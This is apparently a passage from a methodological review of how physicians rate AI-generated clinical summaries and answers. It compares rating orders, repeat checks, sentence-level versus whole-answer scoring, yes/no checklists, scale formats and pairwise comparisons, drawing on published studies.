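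If physicians all use the same order and tend to drift in the same direction, adding more of them only makes the false gap look more certain. A shared order can also raise measured reliability, because a decline that all raters share looks like a real difference between early and late texts. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the plan for the English trial, raises a similar concern about missed cancers. If both readers go through a batch in the same order, any lapse in attention affects the same women.

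Giving each rater a separate random order solves most of this at no cost. In the example, a random order would leave a chance gap of about 0.02 for one physician, and such gaps would average out over several physicians. Rating both systems' notes for one patient together removes nearly all the drift and saves reading time, but it encourages raters to judge the notes against each other, so the team should also randomise which note comes first.

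Randomising the order of texts within a round does not remove order effects between rounds. If a hospital's physicians rate each new release of a system as it comes out, they rate the releases in a fixed order, oldest first. If scores fall from spring to autumn, either the system got worse or the physicians got stricter. The hospital can find out which by mixing some of the spring texts into the autumn round without telling the raters.

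### Hidden repeats and their cost

Hidden repeats, which are texts that a rater unknowingly scores twice, measure self-consistency. In Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, two researchers judged whether uses of a phrase in scientific papers were annoying. In each batch, 40 early items reappeared under new labels. The researchers repeated their own judgments 76% and 84% of the time. They agreed with each other on 74% of items, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.18. Clinical studies with many high scores should therefore report a chance-corrected figure for repeats too.

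A longer gap between ratings makes raters less likely to remember their scores. A physician may well remember an unusual case from last week. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), two annotators scored 250 texts again after four months. They recognised some texts but could not recall their scores. The correlations between their first and second scores were 0.58 and 0.42, but would probably be higher for typical texts, because annotators had disagreed strongly on 220 of these.

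A physician who rates 150 texts at 10 minutes each works for 25 hours. Repeating 10% of the texts to check consistency adds 15 ratings, or 2.5 hours per rater. For five physicians paid $100 an hour, the repeats cost $1,250. Fifteen repeats are too few to measure one physician's consistency precisely. If the true correlation between a physician's first and second scores is 0.6, the 95% interval would run from about 0.13 to 0.85. Pooling the five physicians narrows it to between 0.41 and 0.74, which is enough to tell whether inconsistency is a serious problem for the panel.

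Repeats are an inefficient way to look for drift. If the texts are in random order, a team can compare each physician's average score for the first 75 texts with the average for the last 75. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, that difference has a standard error of 0.13, compared with about 0.18 for the average change between first and second scores on 15 repeats. Repeats can also miss careless reading, since a rater who gives every text a 4 is perfectly consistent.

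### Other checks and limits

Detecting careless reading requires texts with known errors, which would serve the same purpose as the pre-scored recordings that Ling and colleagues used. A clinical team could plant errors in a few summaries and place those summaries both early and late in the session. Timing logs cost less but are weaker evidence of carelessness, because the English experts sped up without missing more cancers. The logs are most useful for catching impossibly fast ratings, such as a two-minute rating of a summary that comes with 3,000 words of notes.

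A cap of about two hours per session is a reasonable default, although the support for it comes from speech scoring. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues found that recall rates rose again after breaks, to 4.7% after 20 minutes or more and to 5% after at least eight hours. Text raters may likewise be stricter just after a break, so the team should log when breaks happen. The same researchers advise letting experts choose how long their sessions last, whereas some cervical screening rules require a break every 10 to 15 minutes. Before each new batch, a team can also have all raters score a few shared cases and discuss the anchors again, ideally with cases whose scores do not count in the results.

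Statistical models can correct for some of the remaining drift. In the model that Uto proposes,

log-odds(score k against k − 1) = 1.7 × (θ − βₜ − dₖ)

where θ is the quality of the text, βₜ is the rater's severity in period t, and dₖ is how reluctant that rater is to move up from score k − 1 to k. The dₖ terms can reveal narrowing. When Uto told one scorer to use mainly the middle three scores, the model picked it up. It also assumes that severity in one period is close to severity in the last, which helps when data are sparse. In simulations with two raters per text, this assumption reduced the typical error in the severity estimates from 0.40 to 0.28.

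A small clinical study may have too few ratings for such a model, but researchers can still add each text's position in the rating order to an ordinary ordinal regression. If all of one system's notes came first, neither method can separate differences between the systems from changes in the rater's severity, because the two coincide.

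## Experiments on the design of rating scales

A team can also change how much text physicians judge at once, whether they answer with a number or a yes or no, and how many points the scale has. Few experiments have compared such designs, and most used raters who were not clinicians. The main exception is *CQA-Eval*, in which six physicians rated the same answers in two ways.

### Whole answers and single sentences

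Bologna and colleagues took 100 questions that patients had sent to K Health, a digital health service. Each question had three answers, one by a physician, one by GPT-4 and one by Meta's Llama 3.1. Each of two groups of three physicians rated the 150 answers to half of the questions. They used a five-point scale from "disagree" to "agree" to rate whether an answer was correct by current medical knowledge, was relevant to the question, and told the patient about risks.

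In one version, the physician scored the answer as a whole. In the other, the screen highlighted up to six randomly chosen sentences, one at a time, and the physician scored each with the full answer in view. Every physician rated their answers both ways, in alternating blocks.

Before measuring agreement, Bologna and colleagues merged the five points into three: positive, neutral and negative. They also combined the sentence scores into a yes/no verdict on each answer. One incorrect sentence made an answer incorrect, while one relevant sentence was enough to make it relevant. The table gives agreement as Randolph's kappa:

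| Quality | Whole answer | By sentence | Sentences combined into a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

It makes sense that raters agree less on relevance when they rate single sentences rather than whole answers. One patient asked whether Accutane is an antibiotic and whether it could harm a baby. The physician's answer mentions that the drug treats severe acne. Two raters can easily disagree on whether that sentence is relevant, even if both think the whole answer is. Risks are hard to judge in both formats, because the rater has to think of warnings the answer leaves out.

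Rating six sentences took almost twice as long as rating a whole answer (459.8 seconds against 239.3). In a survey afterwards, the physicians rated the effort of sentence scoring at 4.83 out of 7 and that of whole-answer scoring at 4.00. But they found sentence scoring less frustrating (1.50 against 2.50). With only six respondents, these differences could easily be due to chance. The physicians were about equally confident in their scores with both methods.

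### Agreement on nearly perfect answers

The gain in agreement on correctness may not be real. Randolph's kappa tends to be high when nearly all scores are positive, and sentence scores for correctness averaged about 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. With three categories, a kappa of 0.90 means that two physicians gave the same score 93% of the time, but they would agree 94% of the time if each marked a random 97% of sentences as correct.

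The published averages allow a rough correction that estimates chance agreement from the actual share of positive scores, as Fleiss' kappa does. The result depends on how many of the other scores were neutral, which presumably count as half in the averages, so the table gives a range:

| Quality | Whole answer | By sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, Randolph's kappa | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Correctness, corrected | 0.20 to 0.53 | 0 to 0.46 |
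| Relevance, Randolph's kappa | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Relevance, corrected | 0.24 to 0.54 | At most 0.20 |

On these estimates, scoring by sentence does not improve agreement on correctness, and it still lowers agreement on relevance. The correction is crude, but it shows that the rise from 0.74 to 0.90 could come entirely from the larger share of positive scores.

Merging the points also raises agreement, because most disagreements on a five-point scale are small. The radiologists in the study by Jang and colleagues gave the same score to a set of search keywords only 41% of the time, but came within one point 80% of the time. For the relevance of research papers, the figures were 59% and 95%. *CQA-Eval* merged "partially agree" into "agree". Because the answers were so good, physicians may have recorded most of their doubts as "partially agree".

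The physicians also rated six answers again at the end of the study. For correctness, they repeated their own whole-answer scores 97.2% of the time and their sentence scores 86.4%. Six answers are too few for a firm conclusion, but if sentence scoring made correctness easier to judge, one would expect physicians to repeat their sentence scores more often than their whole-answer scores.

### LongEval and the case for smaller units

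The idea of testing sentence scores came from *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023). Freelance raters, who were not clinicians, judged 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles for faithfulness, meaning whether the source supports what the summary states. In the coarse version, each rater gave the whole summary one score, on a scale of 1 to 100 for stories and a five-point scale for articles. In the fine version, raters marked each clause as supported or not, and the score was the share of supported clauses.

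When raters scored summaries clause by clause, the standard deviation between their scores for the same story summary fell from 18.5 to 6.8 on a common 100-point scale, and from 14.0 to 7.8 over all the material. Some of the drop is automatic, because a clause score averages many small judgments and their errors partly cancel. Raters can also reach the same score for different reasons. If two raters each mark two of 20 clauses as unsupported, both give 90%, even if they marked different clauses.

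A smaller spread between raters would also mean little if the summaries' scores had moved closer together. The lower uncertainty in results based on clause scores is more convincing. When Krishna and colleagues used the ratings of article summaries to test automatic metrics, the average uncertainty in the correlations was 0.15 with clause scores and 0.35 with whole-summary scores. The systems ranked in the same order with both methods.

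Clause scoring therefore probably helps when raters check a summary against its source. But the experiment changed both the size of the unit and the type of scale, so it cannot show which change helped.

### Rating only some of the sentences

Fine-grained rating would be cheaper if raters could skip part of the text. Bologna and colleagues found that scores from three sentences correlated above 0.8 with scores from all six. They estimated that rating three sentences costs about half as much as rating six, or roughly the same as a whole-answer rating. In *LongEval*, scores from half of the clauses gave a similar ranking of summaries to scores from all of them (a Kendall correlation of 0.78 to 0.89), but the spread between raters grew by 30% to 40%.

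The correlation of 0.8 is inflated because the three sentences are part of the six. Even if the sentence scores within an answer were uncorrelated, a random half would have a correlation of about 0.7 with the total.

Scoring half of a summary's sentences also takes more than half as long as scoring them all, because raters must first get to know the source. In one *LongEval* experiment, raters needed a median of 115.6 seconds for each of the first five clauses of a summary, but 41.4 seconds per clause overall. Highlighting the matching passages in the source did not help much. Raters were 93% accurate without the highlights and 92% accurate with them, and most said they had to read the whole document anyway. If a physician spends 7 of 10.9 minutes reading a patient's record, as in the earlier budget, scoring half of the summary's sentences saves at most about 18% of the time.

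The greater risk is missing a rare error. If one sentence in an eight-sentence answer is dangerous, a random sample of three sentences will miss it five times out of eight. Three physicians who score the same sample will miss it just as often, but if each scores a separate random sample, the chance that all three miss it falls to 24%. Krishna and colleagues warn that partial rating may fail when summaries contain very few errors, though the systems they tested made many. Their warning applies to *CQA-Eval* because its answers contained hardly any errors.

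The physicians in *CQA-Eval* could see the whole answer, so they may well have read a dangerous sentence that was not highlighted, but they had nowhere to record it. One additional question about the whole text would solve this.

### Errors between sentences

Research on machine translation has examined what raters miss when they score single sentences. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), professional translators showed no significant preference between human and machine translations when they compared single sentences, but they preferred the human ones when they compared whole documents. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes a machine translation that gave a festival two different names in consecutive sentences, either of which looks fine on its own.

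Showing raters the whole document may not be enough to make their scores reflect its coherence. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) had ten professional translators score Korean translations piece by piece, with the full document in view. Some of the documents were patchworks of several systems' output. The patchworks averaged 86.9 out of 100 and the coherent documents 86.1, a difference too small to matter. The scoring form had no place to record coherence, but when raters were shown two versions of a passage and asked which came from a single translator, they picked the coherent one 87.3% of the time.

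The patchworks were inconsistent mainly in style and terminology, and a physician would probably react more strongly to a clinical contradiction. Still, a discharge summary might record a penicillin allergy in one sentence and a prescription for amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, in another, and both sentences would get full marks for accuracy if they matched the record.

### Length bias and halo effects

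In *CQA-Eval*, the rating method also changed which author came out best for correctness:

| Author | Mean length in tokens (words or parts of words) | Whole answer | By sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 106 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | 124 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 | 170 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters mistook length for quality when they scored whole answers. The results fit this explanation, since the shortest answers gained most from sentence scoring and the longest gained nothing. However, physicians may have marked short answers down for omissions, which can make an answer misleading even if every sentence in it is true. The instructions did not count omissions as errors of correctness, but physicians may have counted them anyway. Length also varied only with who wrote the answer, so its effect cannot be separated from other differences between writers.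 Researchers could test for length bias directly by having physicians rate GPT-4's answers alongside shortened versions that make the same medical claims.

The same numbers may reflect a halo effect, in which a rater's impression of one quality affects the scores for others. Physicians' answers scored lowest for relevance in both versions. They also scored lowest for correctness when raters scored whole answers, but that gap disappeared when raters scored each sentence. Perhaps raters who found a short answer less helpful also marked it as less correct. Walker and colleagues' study of emergency notes also suggests a halo effect, since each rater gave a note similar scores on all nine items but the raters did not agree with each other.

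None of these studies tested this directly by varying whether the items appeared together. A team with two or more raters per text can get some idea from its existing ratings. It can compare the correlation between accuracy and style scores from the same physician with the correlation between one physician's accuracy scores and another's style scores for the same notes. If the first is 0.6 and the second 0.2, most of the first correlation comes from the rater rather than the notes.

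### Yes/no criteria

Yes/no criteria like those in HealthBench are an alternative to Likert items. *A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models* (Mallinar, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) used them only to check how well answers about metabolic health used the patient's data. RubricsTree, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) developed at Google, is broader. A physician and eight health researchers and engineers wrote its more than 100 yes/no criteria after reviewing about 4,000 user questions. Software selects the criteria that apply to each question.

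RubricsTree reported an ICC of 0.876 between a language model's scores and those of six experts, only one of them a physician. The result does not show that clinicians agree more with each other on yes/no criteria than on Likert items.

*ClinConsensus* (2026) compares the judgments of two groups of physicians, one mostly junior and one mostly senior. Both groups judged the same answers from 11 models to Chinese-language cases, each with 30 yes/no criteria, which gave 82,500 matched decisions. Agreement, measured by macro-F1 (a score that gives equal weight to criteria met and not met), averaged 0.772 and ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on the model. Because the physicians marked about half of the criteria as met, this average corresponds to about 77% agreement and a kappa of roughly 0.54. Pairs of physicians in HealthBench agreed about as often, but most criteria there were met, so kappa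 was only 0.38. Neither study had physicians score the same answers on Likert items.

Answering a yes/no question can still require a subjective judgement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed more on HealthBench criteria with more evaluative wording. Each standard-deviation increase in such wording raised the odds of disagreement by about 22%, although wording explained only about 1% of the variation. Physicians also tended to agree on clearly good and clearly bad answers and to split on borderline ones. Two physicians who find an answer borderline can both give it a 3 on a five-point scale, but they may答 differently when they can only choose yes or no.

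Replacing a rating scale with a yes/no question loses statistical information. Suppose that physicians' impressions of quality follow a bell curve. A yes/no question that divides the texts in half keeps 64% of the information about the difference between two systems' averages, so a study needs about 1.6 times as many ratings. If 90% of the responses are "yes", the question keeps only 34%, and the study needs about three times as many. A yes/no criterion is then worthwhile only if it is much quicker to judge, much more consistent or closer to what the team wants to know.

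### What a checklist total hides

Many clinical questions have a yes/no answer, and developers can use a list of criteria to see exactly what went wrong. But when a team adds the criteria into a total score, an answer can earn points for clear communication and disclaimers while missing the diagnosis. In *ClinConsensus*, models met 60.2% of such general criteria but only 38.8% of criteria about the clinical content of the case. In one case of suspected lung inflammation from cancer immunotherapy, every model left out the specialised tests and treatment steps, yet the answers met 27.6% of the criteria on average.

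*ClinConsensus* gives an answer no credit until it meets ten criteria, the average number met by physician-written answers. This prevents answers from earning credit for a few isolated points, but because any ten criteria will do, an answer can still pass without meeting the most important one.

Physicians' own answers met a surprisingly low 34% of the criteria on average, whereas physicians judging the models' answers marked 51% to 54% as met. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different samples of cases. But a 30-item list favors answers that mention many things, and physicians tend to write short answers. Yes/no criteria may therefore be biased toward longer answers too.

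Weights are another problem. To avoid setting weights by hand, RubricsTree arranges its criteria in branches and divides each branch's weight equally among its parts. A criterion's weight therefore depends on how many parts the designers divided the branch into. If safety makes up a quarter of the total and contains ten equally weighted criteria, an answer that fails to send a patient with chest pain to the emergency department loses 2.5% of the total score. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the software may sometimes skip rare but safety-critical criteria.

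A team can give more weight to serious failures, as Shah and colleagues' clinicians did in their rubrics, or treat failure on some criteria as failure of the whole text. It should also keep one overall question, because a checklist only covers the problems its designers thought of.

### Scale points, sliders and midpoints

Increasing a scale from five points to seven adds little information. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a five-point scale can keep up to 92% of the information and a seven-point scale up to 96%, provided raters use the whole scale. If 80% of scores are 5s and the rest are 4s, the five-point scale keeps only about half of the information. Rewriting the anchors to spread out the scores of good texts would help far more than adding two points.

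In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students scored 150 items, ranging from news summaries to moral dilemmas, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The ICC for the panel average was 0.957, 0.941 and 0.953, respectively. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the reliability of a single rater was 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63, so the finer scales were no more reliable than the 0–5 scale. The students could use fractions, which gave even the 0–5 scale more than six possible scores, so the experiment is a better test of the range of numbers than of the number of response options.

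Han, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Baby Bear*, compared a labelled seven-point scale, a slider and a blank line that raters click on. Crowd workers used them to judge how positive 100 product reviews were, with ten ratings per review and format:

| Format | Single-rater ICC | Correlation of average with the reviewer's stars |
|---|---|---|
| Seven points | 0.74 | 0.881 |
| Slider | 0.74 | 0.881 |
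| Blank line | 0.64 | 0.877 |
| Seven points, split into positive and negative | 0.60 | 0.828 |
| Slider, split | 0.65 | 0.872 |
| Blank line, split | 0.65 | 0.879 |

Han and colleagues recommend the slider because it was the quickest and, when each review was rated only once, gave the ranking closest to one from repeated comparisons. But saving a few seconds per score would hardly matter to a physician who spends ten minutes on a summary. Labelled points are also useful in clinical work because each can describe a consequence for the patient.

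The split versions asked separately how negative and how positive the review was and offered a box for neutral. They took longer to complete, and for the seven-point scale and the slider they were also less reliable. The experiment does not isolate the effect of a midpoint, because the split versions also doubled the number of questions. In clinical ratings, a neutral score for accuracy can mean either that the text is half right or that the rater could not find the relevant part of the record. A separate "could not check" option keeps the second case out of the average.

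Neither experiment varied the wording of the anchors. The argument for better anchors comes mostly from scales that worked poorly, such as the one in Kawai and colleagues' pathology study, where a score of 2 was ambiguous.

### Rewriting one item

Suppose a hospital asks physicians to check discharge summaries against patients' records and rate each summary on the item "The summary is accurate, 1 to 5". The item does not specify whether omissions count or whether one grave error is worse than several trivial ones. If the only mistake is a wrong dose, one physician may give a 4 because everything else is right, and another may give a 1 because the patient could die.

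A better version has separate questions for accuracy and harm. The accuracy question could be: "How many statements in the summary does the record contradict or fail to support? Ignore style, omissions and how serious the errors are."

| Score | Anchor |
|---|---|
| 5 | None |
| 4 | One |
| 3 | Two or three |
| 2 | Four or five |
| 1 | Six or more |
| No score | I could not check the summary against the record |

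The harm question could be: "Suppose the next clinician relies on this summary without opening the record. What is the worst harm that an error, contradiction or omission could plausibly cause? Copy the sentence that could cause it, or name what is missing."

| Level | Anchor |
|---|---|
| None | No effect on the patient's care |
| Minor | An unnecessary call, test or delay, but no injury |
| Moderate | Temporary injury or additional treatment |
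| Severe | Permanent injury or death |

A summary whose only error is a tenfold overdose of a blood thinner now gets a 4 for accuracy and "severe" for harm. A summary with four wrong appointment dates gets a 2 for accuracy and probably "minor" for harm. Both could have received a 3 on the old item.

The hospital can average the accuracy scores but should count the severe ratings individually. Physicians will still disagree about harm, but the copied sentence shows whether one of them missed the error or both saw it and judged the danger differently.

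The boundaries between the accuracy scores are guesses, chosen for summaries of about 300 words. If nearly all summaries in a pilot of 20 or 30 get the same score, the team should move the boundaries or record the number of errors instead.

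## Comparing texts in place of scoring them

When nearly every summary earns a 4 or a 5, a team can rewrite the scale's anchors or ask physicians which of two summaries is better. Physicians who have to choose can't rate both summaries equally high. How strict each physician is also stops mattering, because even one who dislikes all generated text has to pick one of the two.

### Pairs, rankings and best-worst choices

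In a pairwise comparison, the rater reads two texts and picks the better one, either overall or on a single quality such as accuracy. Some designs allow a tie. In a ranking, the rater puts several texts in order. In best-worst scaling, the rater sees a small set of texts, usually four, and names only the best and the worst.

If a physician names A as the best of four texts and D as the worst, then A beats B, C and D, and B and C beat D. These two answers determine five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of B and C unknown. Researchers usually show each text in several sets. A text's score is the share of times raters called it the best minus the share of times they called it the worst. For example, a text that appears in eight sets and is called the best in four and the worst in one scores 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375.

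Comparing every text with every other takes N(N − 1)/2 judgments, which is 1,225 for 50 texts and 4,950 for 100. Best-worst scaling typically uses 1.5 to 2 sets per text, or 150 to 200 sets for 100 texts. Most evaluations are meant to rank systems rather than individual texts, so raters need to compare only texts about the same patient. For 100 patients, two systems require 100 comparisons, and four systems require 600 because each patient has six pairs.

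### The Bradley-Terry model

Researchers need a way to turn a pile of choices into one score per system. Most use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each system a score and assumes that

log-odds(A beats B) = a − b

where a and b are the two systems' scores. Suppose a hospital has three versions of a summary system, and physicians prefer A to B in 60 of 100 comparisons and B to C in 60 of 100. The log-odds of 60 to 40 are 0.41. If C's score is set at 0, B gets 0.41 and A gets 0.81. The model then predicts that physicians will prefer A to C 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two.

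If the hospital compares A with C and physicians choose A only 55 times out of 100, no set of scores fits all three results. The software then finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable, which are about 0.40 for A, 0.20 for B and 0 for C. These scores predict that physicians will choose A over B 55% of the time, B over C 55% and A over C 60%. A poor fit can be due to chance, or it can mean that a single score cannot capture quality. For example, physicians may be comparing A with B on accuracy and A with C on length.

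The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of the predictions. A score of 0.81 therefore has meaning only relative to the scores of the other systems in the study.

### Experiments against rating scales

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared the two methods on 3,207 English words and short phrases. Crowd workers rated how positive each term was on a nine-point scale, with 20 ratings per term. Workers also made the same number of best-worst choices, picking the most and least positive term from sets of four. To measure reliability, Kiritchenko and Mohammad randomly split the judgments in half, ranked the terms from each half and correlated the rankings. With ten judgments per term in each half, the correlation was 0.98 for best-worst choices and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst choices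 reached 0.95 with only three judgments per term.

Tests on longer material gave more mixed results. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021) had crowd workers either rank five summaries of a news article or score each one on a seven-point scale. Ranking gave better agreement on coherence and took less time for the same precision, but scoring gave better agreement on repetition. Most of the summaries had none, and the ranking did not allow ties, so workers had to invent an order.

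Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, asked crowd workers how faithful summaries were to news articles. In one collection, where the four systems' summaries were close in quality, best-worst scaling was far better than a five-point scale at reproducing the order of the systems (a split-half correlation of 0.88 against 0.46). In another, where quality varied more, the five-point scale did slightly better (0.93 against 0.90).

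So when the texts were close in quality, comparison worked better in one experiment and scoring worked better in the other. This is probably because the news summaries still differed slightly in their facts, which a forced choice revealed, whereas summaries without repetition were tied. Two clinical notes with no errors are also tied for accuracy, and physicians should be able to record a tie.

*To Rate or Not To Rate* (Wolfert, Girard and colleagues, 2021) tested both methods with 100 lay viewers, who judged videos of a gesturing avatar. Comparisons were more reliable than ratings. They were also faster, at 25 seconds per pair of videos against 31, but this may be because only the comparison format let viewers play both videos at once. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings both ways, and comparisons gave more consistent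 rankings.

The experiment closest to clinical work used images. In *How subjective CT image quality assessment becomes surprisingly reliable*, Hoeijmakers, Martens and colleagues (2024) had five radiologists and a resident judge two sets of 50 abdominal scans, one with large differences in quality and one with small. They used a sorting algorithm that counts A as better than C if A beats B and B beats C, which reduced the 1,225 possible pairs in each set to about 220.

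| Study | What raters judged | Measure | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiritchenko and Mohammad | Words and phrases | Split-half correlation | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Steen and Markert | Coherence of summaries | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Steen and Markert | Repetition in summaries | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Tang and colleagues | Faithfulness, similar summaries | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.04 | 0.16 |
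| Tang and colleagues | Faithfulness, varied summaries | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Wolfert and colleagues | Gesture videos | Panel ICC | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Zhao, Lin and colleagues | Paintings | Kendall's W (agreement between rankings) | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Hoeijmakers and colleagues | Scans, large differences | Panel ICC | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Hoeijmakers and colleagues | Scans, small differences | Panel ICC | 0.28 | 0.56 |

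The radiologists took about three times as long to compare as to rate. By the Spearman-Brown formula, tripling the number of raters on the Likert scale would have raised the panel ICC from 0.67 to 0.86 for the first set of scans and from 0.28 to 0.53 for the second. For the same total time, ratings would have done better than comparisons on the first set, where the scans differed a lot, and about equally well on the second, where they differed little. Comparison has an advantage when a hospital has only six radiologists and cannot find 18.

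The ICCs also favour comparison because of how they were calculated. Hoeijmakers and colleagues measured absolute agreement, which falls when raters differ in strictness, and some of the radiologists consistently gave lower scores than others. Rankings cannot differ in strictness, since every rater assigns the same ranks from 1 to 50. The gain from comparison would probably be smaller with an ICC for consistency.

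### Reading four long notes at once

Most of these experiments used lay raters, and none used clinical text. The best-known saving, three judgments per term instead of ten, comes from items that a worker can read in a second. Each of the three judgments is a best-worst choice among four terms, so the method requires 12 readings per term, compared with ten for ten ratings.

Suppose reading a text and any record that comes with it takes r minutes, choosing a score takes s minutes, and naming the best and worst of four texts after reading them takes 2s minutes. Ten ratings per text then take 10r + 10s minutes, and three best-worst choices per text take 12r + 6s minutes. Best-worst scaling is quicker only if reading a text takes less than twice as long as choosing a score.

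Clinical summaries are far from that limit. If choosing the scores takes one of the 10.9 minutes per rating in the PDSQI-9 study, ten ratings of each of 100 summaries take about 182 hours. The best-worst design takes 208 hours, about 14% more, instead of saving 70%. When the four summaries in a set describe the same patient, the physician reads the record only once, which roughly halves the time for both methods but still leaves best-worst scaling slightly slower.

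This assumes that the advantage in reliability carries over from words to summaries, which nobody has tested. Physicians would also read a summary faster the second time they saw it. But a physician comparing summaries of four different patients has to keep four medical histories in mind, and may choose the one that is easiest to remember.

Comparing texts can still save money when the alternative takes longer than a simple rating. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) estimates that ranking translations side by side costs about a third less than marking every error in them. However, ranking does not give developers a list of the errors.

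### Clinicians choosing between answers

*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where clinicians enter their own medical questions and see answers from two randomly chosen models. They can prefer either answer, call a tie or reject both. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had given 1,571 preferences on 12 models. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so each pair had about 24 preferences on average. The top two models on the published leaderboard were not significantly different.

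Clinicians took an average of 2.5 minutes per pair, but the median was only 55 seconds. The answers they preferred had a median length of 4,386 characters and the others 3,804, so a typical pair had roughly 1,400 words. That is too much to read carefully in 55 seconds, although clinicians may have started reading while the answers were still appearing. They gave reasons for only 153 preferences. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy.

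Wu and colleagues added length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model to see whether style was driving the ranking. Bold text raised an answer's chances of being preferred and lists lowered them, while length had no significant effect of its own. The models' scores hardly changed (a correlation of 0.96 with the originals). Clinicians may still reward answers that sound thorough, which counts of characters and bold words cannot measure.

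*Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues, 2025) uses a more controlled design. Its 500 test cases were newly written so that no model could have seen them in training. They covered summaries, questions about clinical notes, questions about research, and general medical questions. Three physicians saw the models' outputs in shuffled order, without the models' names. They judged factuality, clinical relevance and conciseness separately, each time choosing one output, "neutral", or "none" if no output was good enough.

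When judging the factuality of summaries, the physicians preferred a small medical model in 47% of cases and GPT-4o in 25%. They called 22% neutral, which leaves about 6% for "none". John Snow Labs, which ran the study, owns the small model. The company's article calls the physicians employees in one place and external contractors in another. Blinding reduces the risk of favouritism, but the company also chose the tasks and had trained its model to be brief, which helps it on conciseness.

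The physicians still disagreed when they compared texts. For factuality, the single-rater ICC between this model and GPT-4o was 0.08 for absolute agreement and 0.14 for consistency. When the physicians repeated their judgments two weeks later, about 83% of their choices were the same, and their ICCs with their own earlier choices were between 0.60 and 0.93. Each physician apparently had a fairly stable view that differed from the others' views. The ICCs are rough because they treat the four options as numbers, and "none" has no natural place between one model and the other. Stable disagreement about factuality suggests that the physicians were checking different things, which a forced choice does not correct.

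### What clinicians' preferences follow

The largest test of whether clinicians prefer safer answers is *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026). It uses data from MOOVE, an online platform where more than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries made 26,804 blind comparisons between answers from 13 models. The clinicians also scored the answers from −2 to +2 on qualities such as harmlessness and accuracy. A score of −1 or −2 counts as a failure, meaning the answer could mislead or endanger a patient.

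The most preferred model failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, and the runner-up in 7.2%. Calculated from the published scores of 12 models, the correlation between preference and this failure rate is about −0.06, which is practically no relation. The article gives −0.61, which does not match those scores. However, the models did not all answer the same questions. Some had to interpret heart tracings, where 89.9% of answers failed on harmlessness or accuracy, so a model's failure rate partly reflects the cases it received.

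It is more useful to analyse differences within each comparison, where both answers address the same question. In 5,168 comparisons, the same clinician had scored both answers. Elhassan and colleagues subtracted the rejected answer's scores from the chosen answer's, then tried to predict each choice from three separate groups of differences. The safety group contained the clinician's scores for accuracy and harmlessness. The surface group contained the clinician's scores for clarity and completeness, and length as counted by computer. The third group covered cautious behaviour, meaning whether an answer refused or escalated the case.

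They measured each group's predictive power with a pseudo-R², which is 0 when the predictors are no better than a coin toss and approaches 1 when they predict every choice with certainty:

| Predictors | Pseudo-R² | Published share |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 | 48.3% |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 51.6% |
| Refusal and escalation | 0.0002 | 0.1% |
| All of them together | 0.731 | – |

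The safety scores and surface features overlap heavily, so the shares don't show that half of a clinician's preference came from safety and half from surface. The two groups' separate pseudo-R² values add up to 1.14, while all the predictors together reach only 0.731. Adding the safety scores to a model that already has the others raises the pseudo-R² by about 0.14, and adding the surface features raises it by 0.18. The remaining 0.41, more than half of the total, could belong to either group. Answers that clinicians find accurate also tend to seem clear and complete to them.

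The order of the two groups also depends on which group includes completeness. Elhassan and colleagues count it as a surface feature, but an answer that leaves out a warning sign is both incomplete and dangerous. Moving completeness to the safety group could easily reverse the order, since the two values are so close (0.551 and 0.588).

Clinicians rarely contradicted their own scores directly, choosing the answer they had scored as less harmless in 4.0% of comparisons and the one they had scored as less accurate in 2.1%. Elhassan and colleagues give more weight to the finding that the chosen answer was no better on harmlessness in 46.0% of comparisons, but most of these were ties. When clinicians gave the two answers different harmlessness scores, as they did in 58% of comparisons, they chose the safer one 93% of the time. When the accuracy scores differed, they chose the more accurate answer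 97% of the time.

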